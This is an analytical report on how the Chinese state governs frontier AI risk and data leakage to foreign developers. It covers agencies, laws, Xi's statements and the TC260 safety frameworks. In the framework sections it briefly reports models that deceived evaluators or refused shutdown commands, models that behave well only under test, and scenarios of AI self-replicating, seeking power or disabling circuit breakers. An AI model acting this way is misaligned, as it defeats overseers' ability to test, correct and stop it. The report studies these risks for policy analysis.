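# How the Chinese state handles frontier AI risk and leaks to foreign AI developers

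## The Chinese bodies that govern AI and the terms they use

The Chinese Communist Party and about a dozen ministries, commissions and technical committees under it make China's policy on artificial intelligence. Since 2022 they have written detailed rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. They later turned to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One of their concerns is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside effective human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Another is the leakage of sensitive Chinese information to foreign AI developers, and of Chinese models and expertise abroad. Officials use the same word for "safety" and "security" when they discuss these issues, in documents that range from statutes to posts on a phone app.

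### From the Party leadership to the ministries

Authority runs from the Party to the government. The Politburo is at the top, and its Standing Committee, a small group led by Xi Jinping, decides the most important questions. Party commissions each set policy for a whole field and hold the ministries to it. The Central National Security Commission, which Xi chairs, does this for all kinds of security, and the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission does it for the internet and data. Most ministries belong to the State Council, China's cabinet, and turn the Party's policies into rules, budgets and inspections.

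In practice, Party and state overlap. Zhuang Rongwen has led the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, since 2018. He also directs the general office of the Party commission above it and is a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 briefing on government AI agencies. Party and state also overlap in lawmaking. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* lists the commission's office as a principal drafter of the law, alongside the legislature's legal staff. The Party's Central Committee approved the State Council's legislative plan for 2026, according to techieray (2026) in *Ctrl+AI+Reg*.

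Different officials bring security and economic issues to Xi. Cai Qi, his chief of staff, sits on both the national security and the cyberspace commissions. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees economic planning and science policy, while Vice Premier He Lifeng handles finance and the trade talks with the United States. Asia Society expects AI threat assessments from the CAC and the security services to reach the top quickly because of Cai's position. This is an inference from the organisation chart, and no one has documented a case of it, but it suggests why a warning framed as a security matter might be heard sooner than one framed as a research problem.

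AI companies deal most often with the CAC, which regulates online content, data and public AI services. It has led the drafting of most AI-specific rules. It also acts as gatekeeper for generative AI by requiring developers of the large language models behind chatbots to go through a security assessment. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, the CAC opened a nationwide campaign in April 2026 against AI services that had skipped mandatory filing, managed training data poorly or failed to label generated content.

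The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the national police, enforces network-security rules inside companies and pursues cybercrime, AI-enabled fraud and deepfake offences. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), headed by Chen Yixin, is the main civilian intelligence and counter-espionage agency, and it approaches AI as a matter of espionage and secrecy. *Counter-Espionage and State Security* (Greitens, 2025) traces the MSS to the 1983 merger of a police counter-intelligence department with a Party investigation department, partly to guard against infiltration as China opened to foreigners. Reforms in 2016–17 moved control of its local bureaus from provincial governments to the ministry's own hierarchy. The ministry has since become much more visible, but this is weak evidence that it influences AI policy.

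The economic ministries have other priorities. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry and helps write its technical standards. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) funds research and sets science policy, and one of its vice ministers has represented China at international AI safety meetings. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, steers investment in data centres and computing power, and has gained influence over how Chinese AI firms restructure abroad. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export controls on technology, although the NDRC can bypass it and intervene in sensitive cases.

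TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity and data security, sits below the ministries. It writes the technical details that companies use to show compliance. It also published the AI Safety Governance Framework, the official text closest to a Chinese list of frontier risks.

None of these bodies has the job of testing a frontier model and deciding whether its developer may release it. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which the power to act on model evaluations belongs to agencies that lack the skill to evaluate models, rather than to the institutes that have it. Its briefing finds much the same gap in Washington. China's best-known safety network, the China AI Safety and Development Association, does not test models itself, although several of its member institutes do. Legal 500 describes the CAC as having a central coordinating role. This is compatible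 with Asia Society's account, since a regulator can coordinate the supervision of public chatbots without having anyone who can tell whether a model would help to build a pathogen.

### Anquan and the holistic view of national security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Engineers use it to mean protection from accidents, the police from crime, intelligence officers from espionage, and propaganda officials from political instability. Translators have to choose one English word, and their choice can change what a policy appears to be about.

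Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, the first article in that law to deal with AI, shows the difficulty, because three translations of one phrase in it differ and all are fair. In CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, the state "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision". Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* has "safety supervision" instead of "security supervision". Jiang (2025) used "safety oversight" in *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision*, a report on the change for the state newspaper China Daily.

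Other articles of the same statute support three different readings of that sentence. Article 27 requires network operators to plan for system vulnerabilities, viruses and intrusions, so supervising AI could mean preventing accidents and technical failures. Article 29 forbids the theft of network data, and Article 30 requires operators to assist the police and the national security agencies, so it could equally mean counter-espionage. Article 13 bans the use of networks to incite subversion or separatism, or to spread false information that disrupts economic or social order, so supervising a chatbot could mean controlling what it writes about politics. Article 20 sets no detailed duties that would show which reading is right, so the better guide is who issued a text and what the enforcing agency did next.

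The word's broad meaning fits Xi's security doctrine, the holistic view of national security (总体国家安全观), which he announced in 2014. It extends national security beyond defence to politics, the economy, technology, data and culture. Article 3 of the Cybersecurity Law now names the doctrine as a principle of all cybersecurity work. Greitens, who translates the term as the "comprehensive state security concept", stresses that the doctrine treats foreign and domestic threats as linked and focuses particularly on subversion from outside.

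The doctrine also puts the security of the regime first, as Chen Yixin repeated in a 2024 commentary for the doctrine's tenth anniversary. A model that escapes its operators' control, a foreign chatbot that stores a ministry's files, and a domestic chatbot that gives a forbidden answer about Party history can all count as national security problems, but they don't have equal priority. A statement that AI threatens national security is therefore poor evidence by itself that its author means loss of control.

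### Two directions of leakage

Leakage can mean that information held in China reaches foreign AI developers. For example, an official might paste a draft document into an American chatbot, or a programmer might give a foreign coding assistant access to an employer's source code. The text is then stored on a server abroad, even if nobody meant to spy. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Ministry of State Security (MSS) and the Ministry of Public Security (MPS) enforce the laws on data, state secrets and espionage that apply to such leaks.

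It can also mean that Chinese models and know-how leave the country when technology is sold, a company moves overseas or engineers depart. The main tool for controlling this is MOFCOM's export catalogue, which lists technologies that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. The NDRC is also involved because it monitors strategic companies and capital. Open-weight models make this outflow hard to police because publishing a model's trained parameters, which anyone can then download and run, is a kind of export.

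The two problems call for different rules. A ban on foreign chatbots in government offices would not keep a Chinese model in the country, and export licensing would not stop a civil servant from uploading a file to a foreign chatbot. But the same information can fall under both sets of rules. A valuable training dataset, for example, may be sensitive data under one law and part of a controlled technology under another.

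### The laws officials can use

The National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) sorts data by the harm its leakage could do. Lawmakers adopted it on 10 June 2021, and it took effect on 1 September. Article 21 gives two grades of data extra protection. "Important data", whose leakage could harm national security or the public interest, needs priority protection. "Core data", which bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, people's livelihoods and vital public interests, gets stricter treatment and heavier penalties.

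Under the Data Security Law, local governments and industry regulators decide what counts as important data, as Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021) explains, so the answer can differ between a bank and a carmaker. Inside Privacy's *China Enacts Data Security Law* found it unclear, when the law passed, how a company was to tell whether it held core data. An employee who enters a spreadsheet into a foreign model may not know how the data in it is classified. The Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids, banks and telecoms networks, to store important data and personal information inside China.

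Two other statutes deal with secrets and spying. The legislature revised the 2014 Counter-Espionage Law in 2023, widening the definition of espionage and the range of possible targets. Greitens notes that its implementation was accompanied by detentions of foreign firms' employees and tighter limits on access to data for market research and scholarship. The legislature then revised the Law on Guarding State Secrets in late February 2024, with effect from 1 May. The grades of data impose duties before anything leaks, whereas these older fields of law concern classified material and dealings with foreign intelligence. The agencies that enforce them work largely out of public view.

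The legislature amended the 2016 Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. Besides adding the article on AI, the amendment raised the maximum fine for failures of protection from 1 million to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for operators of critical infrastructure, and from 100,000 to 2 million yuan for other network operators, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The higher maximums apply only where the consequences are grave, such as after a large-scale data leak. The law previously covered overseas attacks on critical infrastructure, and the amendment extended it to any overseas activity that endangers China's cybersecurity. If the consequences are serious, the MPS and other departments may freeze the assets of those responsible. As written, this could apply to a foreign AI company.

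China has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council said in 2023 that it would work towards one, as DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) notes. In March 2026 the head of the legislature promised only to step up research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). The State Council went further in its legislative plan of 11 May and said that comprehensive AI legislation "will be accelerated", in National Law Review's translation.

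An NDRC official repeated the promise on 3 November, speaking of "foundational, comprehensive" legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the next day that China still had no unified national AI law. The legislature's standing committee closed its session on 6 November. The one AI item that Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported from it was the ratification of an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. Legal 500 reports no known official draft. Scholars have published model laws, which have no legal force. One proposes a dedicated regulator and licences for high-risk AI.

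### What each kind of document can do

In the absence of one statute, officials govern AI through many kinds of text, and these differ in legal force.

| Document | Usual issuer | Binding? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Yes | Cybersecurity Law, amended 2025 |
| Departmental rule ("measures" or "provisions") | CAC or a ministry, often jointly | Yes, within the issuer's field | Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 |
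| Mandatory standard (GB) | Standardisation Administration | Yes, in specified areas | GB 45438-2025 on labelling AI content |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | Standardisation Administration | No, but regulators consult it | Many technical standards |
| Guidance or framework | TC260 or a ministry | No | AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Draft for comment | Any of these bodies | No | Data rules for AI, November 2026 |
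| Social-media notice | A ministry's own account | No | MSS posts on WeChat |

Measures titled "interim" or "trial" are in force despite their names, and companies must obey them. The interim measures on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public in China and exclude research and development that the public cannot access. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without being subject to them. Trial measures in force since March 2026 come closer to addressing the problem of control. They require ethics reviews of AI work and may call for outside experts where highly autonomous systems operate in safety-critical settings.

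Recommended standards and guidance often matter more than their formal rank suggests, because regulators use them to judge whether a company has met a binding duty. TC260's framework is not legally binding, but Legal 500 credits it with influencing later rules and standards. The next binding standard may make its recommendations mandatory.

Drafts need more caution because news reports tend to present them as settled. On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration, an agency under the NDRC, published draft "opinions" on data rules for AI and took comments until 6 December, according to Kangxin's *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026). The draft would require AI companies to set up emergency procedures and keep their systems from generating content that endangers national security, infringes trade secrets or goes against mainstream values. A company that took reasonable precautions could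 cite them to reduce its liability, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026). Even in final form, "opinions" are normally policy guidance and rank below departmental rules.

A ministry's social-media notice has no legal force of its own. The MSS opened its WeChat account on 31 July 2023 and uses it to publicise espionage cases and warn the public about foreign intelligence services. Its posts may not reflect the view of the whole government. While Premier Li Qiang and economic officials were courting foreign business at the China Development Forum, the MSS posted a warning about espionage by foreign consultancies. Greitens sees this as either poor coordination or a willingness to contradict other officials in public. Companies still have reason to pay attention to the posts, because the MSS also investigates espionage.

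## How warnings about frontier AI reached China's leaders

### The 2017 plan and the ChatGPT shock

In July 2017 the State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The science ministry (MOST) coordinated the work, and local governments competed for companies with subsidies and research parks. Chinese start-ups attracted 48% of the world's equity funding for AI that year, up from 11% in 2016, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025). Officials mostly knew AI through particular uses, such as face recognition and factory automation. They regulated little because they thought China was still catching up.

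The Politburo held its first study session on AI in October 2018. Xi told scientists there to "bravely venture into the uncharted zones" of the field (quoted in Johnson 2025, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*). He also wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". Party leaders had used versions of that phrase for years. Sheehan (2024, *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing*) thinks they mainly meant national security and China's control of the technology, rather than how the systems behaved.

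Singer and Sheehan argue that policy has since moved in a cycle, with leaders tightening control when Chinese technology looks strong and loosening it when the country seems to be falling behind. Leaders felt strong between 2020 and 2022, as Chinese firms dominated the world face recognition market and the economy grew by 8.4% in 2021. The CAC wrote its rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in this period. The rules required companies to carry out "safety/security evaluations", but these were meant to catch politically sensitive content and infringements of citizens' rights.

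OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed that Chinese developers were behind. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips a month earlier, and China's economic growth fell to 3.1% that year. In April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) drafted rules for generative AI that would have required companies to ensure that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which no company could do. Scholars published objections and Baidu lobbied quietly. The CAC issued a softer version in July, with the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) as second signatory.

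This cycle explains the strictness of content rules quite well, but not the concern about losing control of AI, which grew in 2023 while regulators were becoming less strict. That concern came from a small group of senior academics.

### The advisers

Gao Wen, the computer scientist who lectured the Politburo in 2018, co-wrote a 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work. He and his co-authors feared that such a system could keep improving itself until it far surpassed human abilities, and wrote that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". In September 2021 a Ministry of Science and Technology expert committee led by Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy, issued ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The norms were not legally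 binding and came from only one ministry.

Academics have more say in Chinese technology policy than company executives because they fill the government's advisory bodies. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) singles out Xue and two of his colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Fu Ying. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and his former students have founded several leading AI start-ups. Fu, a former vice foreign minister, led work on a set of AI principles in 2019 and runs a centre that holds talks on AI with American think tanks. Xue advises the State Council and has lectured at three Politburo study sessions, most recently in 2019 on emergency management, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

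Yao had raised safety in talks since about 2020, and did so more often and more urgently after ChatGPT. In October 2023 he and Xue wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, warning of an irreversible loss of human control. They wanted large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In July 2024 Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". At the same event Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, so the experts were giving officials different messages.

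Their language had reached Xi by October 2023, when he introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles. It included a call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", almost the same words Xue's committee had used two years earlier. A few weeks later a MOST vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where China signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. By October 2024 Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had also called for measures to prevent loss of human control, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

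### The Third Plenum of July 2024

In July 2024 the Party put AI safety into a document meant for its own officials, whereas the 2023 initiative and the Bletchley declaration were addressed to foreigners. The document was a resolution on economic and social reform, which the Central Committee adopted at its Third Plenum on 18 July and published on 21 July (CGTN, *Resolution of CPC Central Committee on further deepening reform comprehensively*, 2024). It contains about 300 measures, which the Party wants to complete by 2029.

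Half a sentence is about AI safety. In the official English version, it is a promise to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese (建立人工智能安全监管制度) is closer to "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system".

The word for safety, *anquan*, is ambiguous, so Sheehan interprets this half-sentence by its position in the resolution. It appears in a passage on public safety, after food and drugs, disaster relief and biosafety, while generative AI and public opinion are covered elsewhere. He infers that the leaders meant large-scale dangers to the public, not censorship of chatbots. It is hard to dispute that they did not mean censorship, but less certain that they meant large-scale dangers. The first half of the same sentence, which Bit Wise excerpts in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, is about strengthening cybersecurity, so the drafters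 may have been thinking of attacks on AI systems as much as of systems that escape control.

Official commentary did not settle the matter. The Party's explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". An official from Jiangsu province, writing in the People's Daily, wanted research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, discussed the resolution in an interview on 12 August. According to a summary in the newsletter AI Safety in China, he began his list of aims with stronger Chinese models and computing power and mentioned safety standards later.

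The commitment to an oversight system was new at this level of the Party, but the resolution did not specify which risks the system would cover or who would run it. In September, a framework issued under the CAC's guidance explicitly described loss of control, well before Xi used the term for AI in public.

### A safety institute that does not test models

Some Chinese researchers hoped the plenum would lead to a national AI safety institute like those that Britain and the United States had announced at Bletchley. Several Chinese panellists had welcomed the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up rival bodies, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the Chinese institute. In September, Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

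The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in February 2025, at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Fu Ying, whom the association's website doesn't mention, presented it as China's equivalent of foreign AI safety institutes and said it had government support. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by an American group that campaigns on AI risk, names Xue, Zeng and Yao among the association's leaders. No one has established which ministry backs it, though Singer and colleagues suggest it may be the NDRC.

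CnAISDA's work is mostly abroad. It gives foreign institutes a single Chinese counterpart and lets China discuss frontier risks outside the United Nations, where China usually prefers to handle such questions. At the Paris event, it circulated a proposal for scientists and governments to agree on "red lines" and set early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could threaten human survival. Singer and colleagues found only an English version of its website. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in Chinese.

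The British institute started with £50 million a year and has more than 100 staff, who test models for dangerous abilities such as help with cyberattacks. In mid-2025 CnAISDA had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own. Officials have not explained why they chose a network, but Singer and colleagues infer several reasons from how the body is built. A network spared the government from choosing between the rival groups, and it put no new requirements on developers at a time when leaders wanted growth. Some member institutes were also already testing models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Canada, France and India built their institutes as networks too.

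Even the foreign work was difficult. The United States has placed another CnAISDA member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on its trade blacklist. The Trump administration had also turned against safety as a theme by the time CnAISDA launched. Singapore, however, has worked with the academy on adversarial testing.

### Xi's statements in 2025 and 2026

On 25 April 2025, two months after the Paris summit, the Politburo held its second study session on AI. Party staff prepare such sessions for months and may have the lecturer rehearse three times. ChinaTalk concludes that a session usually consolidates and spreads a view the leader already holds. Xi's remarks afterwards therefore matter more than the lecture by Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist.

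According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" along with its opportunities. He called for faster work on laws and ethical criteria, and for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of expert comments, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI wrote that this was the first time the leadership had called AI risks "unprecedented". Xinhua's summary also gave safety a whole paragraph, rather than the usual sentence or two, and repeated the 2018 aim of "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI.

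Helen Toner of Georgetown University wrote in the same collection that she was struck by how little had changed. Xi did not mention large language models, agents or AGI. Most of the summary is about chips, software, data and talent, and its title is about self-reliance and applications. The Chinese company DeepSeek had restored the leadership's confidence by releasing its R1 model in January, and Xi wanted to build on that.

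Johnson goes further and reads the session as a tacit endorsement of AGI as a goal. He argues that Xi did not need to use the term "AGI" because the Party has counted general models as part of "new generation AI" since 2017. This argument relies heavily on a definition. Even if Johnson is right, the warning may have been sincere, because a state could pursue AGI and also worry about controlling it.

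Xi's other Politburo study sessions show no steady rise in alarm. In November 2025 the Politburo studied online discourse, and the translators of Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) concluded that Xi saw AI more as a help to Party control of the internet than as a threat to it. In January 2026 Yu Xiaohui of CAICT lectured on "future industries". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, says that Xi warned of loss of control at that session, in connection with future technologies in general. On risk, the public summary, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), contains only an instruction to "guard against related risks". Xi may have given the warning in remarks that the summary left out.

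Xi Jinping spoke in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, and the government published the full text. In the official English version, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he said countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". Reuters translated the phrase as "always remain under human control" (*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, The Straits Times, 2026). That demand dated from 2023, and the call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response dated from 2025.

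Near the end, Xi added that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Arcesati calls this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She also notes that he distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks", which could mean he is worried about flaws in the models themselves as well as misuse. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group points to how prominently he featured safety, which leaders used to leave to the end of a speech or mention in passing.

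Neither of them is sure what Xi meant by human control. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech had treated it more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. Arcesati does not think the speech shows concern about AI systems with aims of their own, the usual worry of foreign safety researchers. Xi also used the speech to promote open-source AI and to criticise countries that stretch "the national security concept" in AI.

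### Why attention rose

Nobody outside the leadership knows what its members privately think about AI. When the China Media Project asked Sheehan how well they understand it, he replied that "we don't really know". Explanations therefore have to rely on the timing, wording and audience of public statements.

The wording is some evidence that experts persuaded the leaders. Xue's committee used the phrase about human control in 2021, and it reappeared in Xi's initiative in 2023. ChinaTalk draws a similar link between CnAISDA's Paris proposal and Xi's call for early warning in April 2025. That link is weaker, because Chinese officials use this language for many kinds of emergency. The plenum resolution already had "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control" for biosafety, and Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in the national emergency plan revised in February 2025. CnAISDA's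 Chinese text also mentions only early warning, not thresholds.

Access to Xi is also ambiguous evidence. Xi sent Yao a public letter in 2024, but it praised his scientific work. The Party chooses lecturers who suit the leader's priorities, so an expert's presence may show that the two already agreed. Gao's paper on AGI came three years after his lecture, so it cannot have been why the Party invited him.

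The arrival of capable models explains the timing better. Chinese experts became much more vocal in the first half of 2023, right after ChatGPT's release, and Xi's initiative followed in October. ChinaTalk observes that both Politburo sessions on AI came about two and a half years after a foreign breakthrough. The 2018 session came after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the 2025 session came after ChatGPT's release. With only two cases, this could be a coincidence.

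Lu thinks leaders took the safety of general-purpose models more seriously once Chinese ones approached the frontier. This fits the stronger statements of 2025 and 2026, but the 2023 initiative and the plenum clause came while Chinese developers were still behind. By July 2026, leaders also faced American models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the Ministry of State Security now treats as a danger to infrastructure. New models alone didn't determine what leaders concluded, however. The government first responded to ChatGPT by relaxing its draft rules, and officials needed someone to tell them that a more capable model might also be harder to control.

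Imitation of the foreign debate explains the creation of CnAISDA, whose founders wanted a counterpart to the British and American institutes, but it explains Xi's statements less well. France and India had announced their own institutes in January 2025 without discussing loss of control, and in Paris Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Xi strengthened his language that spring, whereas Chinese leaders who were simply following the foreign conversation would have softened theirs.

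China's wish to lead global governance is easiest to see in the audiences it chooses. Sheehan notes that Chinese officials went to Bletchley fearing exclusion from international rule-making, and Singer and colleagues think the wish to lead was probably the main reason for backing CnAISDA. Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 (Geopolitechs, 2025). A year later, in the week of Xi's speech, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, according to the German broadcaster DW. A country that hopes to host such a body has reason to show that it shares other countries' fears. But diplomacy doesn't explain well why a domestic reform plan would place a clause beside food and drug safety.

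The evidence best supports a combination of shocks from new AI models and diplomatic ambition, with experts supplying much of the vocabulary. It is harder to tell whether the experts also changed the leaders' minds. Domestic testing with its own budget and legal powers would be better evidence that they did than another speech, because China can take part in foreign summits without such testing.

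## What China's AI safety frameworks say about loss of control

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the most detailed official Chinese text on how AI might escape human control. TC260 has published a version every September since 2024, under the guidance of the CAC. Each version lists AI risks and suggests non-binding countermeasures.

### Three versions in three years

The stated purpose of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as more like a "declaration" of goals and principles.

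More people contributed to the 2025 version, which TC260 published with CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre. The framework's acknowledgements include leading government-linked institutes, laboratories and universities, as well as Alibaba and Huawei, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). Some of the companies that would have to apply the measures therefore helped write them. For the 2026 version, TC260 brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), counts 26 participating institutes, universities and companies.

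| Version | Publisher | Main classes of risk | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 9 September 2024 | TC260 | Inherent, application | First official list of AI risks and countermeasures |
| 2.0, 15 September 2025 | TC260 and CNCERT-CC | Inherent, application, derivative | Risk grading; more on open-source models, weapons and jobs |
| 3.0, 14 September 2026 | TC260 | Inherent, application, derivative | Separate treatment of agents and embodied AI |

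Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as poisoned training data or a model whose reasoning nobody can interpret. Application risks arise when people use it, for example to attack a network. Derivative risks, which TC260's English text also calls "secondary" risks, are the wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. Xi used the names of two of these classes in his July 2026 speech when he spoke of "inherent and secondary risks". If he meant them in TC260's sense, "secondary" referred more to social effects than to misuse.

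Loss of control does not fit easily into this scheme. Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a consultancy's summary of the 2024 version, lists it as an application risk, on the same line as social discrimination. Geopolitechs lists AI that becomes self-aware and escapes control as a derivative risk, next to job losses and the electricity use of data centres. Many foreign safety researchers would trace loss of control to the model's training, which would make it an inherent risk.

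### How the wording changed

In 2024 TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtained external resources on its own, replicated itself, became self-aware and sought external power. Such a system might compete with humans for control, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times. Engineers can test parts of this scenario by putting a model in a closed environment and checking whether it copies its own files or acquires computing power. There is no accepted test for self-awareness, but a system could do everything else on the list without it.

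Asia Growth Partners lists grading AI systems, regular audits and the ability to switch to manual operation as 2024 remedies for critical infrastructure. These measures would help a power company whose software had failed, but would do little about a system that had already copied itself to someone else's servers.

In September 2025, TC260 added a first step to the scenario. AI might undergo a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and only then acquire resources, replicate itself and seek power. Inspectors can keep up with gradual progress by testing each new model, but if a system improved abruptly after its last test, the result would be out of date. Regulators would have no time to react, so the controls would have to be in place before the leap.

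Some of the measures in the 2025 version address loss of control. Sheehan and Singer quote a recommendation for "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control and calls for a control system at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". TC260 also added a governance principle of trustworthy application and "preventing loss of control".

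A circuit breaker works only if the system can't disable or avoid it, and an AI that seeks power and copies itself might do either. Developers of open-weight models also can't shut down copies that other people run.

The CAC's website later carried an expert interpretation of the new principle. According to Reuters, the principle was meant to guard against loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development, and the interpretation referred to a possible "AI breaking loose" scenario. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese explainer that the update had brought "existential risks" into policy considerations, such as AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI behaviour. These are expert commentaries, and appearing on an official website does not give one legal force. But the regulator was willing to publish a warning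 about human survival on its own website, which suggests that it cares about more than forbidden content.

In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 wrote that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn and optimise by themselves and improve themselves recursively. It called for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of the technology would exceed what humans can foresee and control. The 2024 scenario was about what one future system might do, whereas this warning is that people could lose control of AI development as a whole. It is also more careful, because it leaves the outcome open and does not depend on AI wanting anything.

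Preventing loss of control is still one of the framework's five principles in 2026. However, a sentence in the same chapter calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing risk the starting point and the goal, so it could be quoted in support of either development or caution.

### Agents and robots in the 2026 version

Much of what is new in the 2026 version concerns agents, AI systems that plan a task and carry it out with software tools. The version also treats embodied AI, which controls a physical machine such as a robot, as a separate source of risk. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the focus on agents in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). He argued that earlier digital technology mostly copied the real world into cyberspace, but what an agent does in cyberspace now affects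 the real world.

The appendix on managing agents takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, three times as many as the appendix on grading. According to OhmyNews, each agent should have its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, and a person should approve high-risk operations. When a company retires an agent, it should withdraw the agent's credentials and end any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to managing staff, from hiring to departure. The comparison fits a company's own agents but not an intruder's agent, which the company would not be managing.

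TC260 also discusses reported cases of models that deceived their evaluators or refused a shutdown command. These cases are better grounds for concern than self-awareness, because other laboratories can try to reproduce them. They also show why the appendix covers permissions and credentials. A model that behaves well only during tests will pass them, so its operator needs limits that don't depend on its good behaviour.

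Loss of control is still only one of many risks listed, which Sheehan and Singer count at nearly thirty in the 2025 version. OhmyNews reports that in 2026 the list included threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and recommendation algorithms that narrow what people read. TC260 also classed supply-chain cut-offs caused by other countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk. The broad meaning of *anquan* allows one document to cover both American chip restrictions and loss of control over AI.

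CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry (MIIT), ranked some of these dangers in a November 2025 report. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT set priorities by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated data leaks from chatbots in some industries a medium priority. It rated loss of control of human-level AI "medium-low" because it thought this very severe but unlikely in the near term. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

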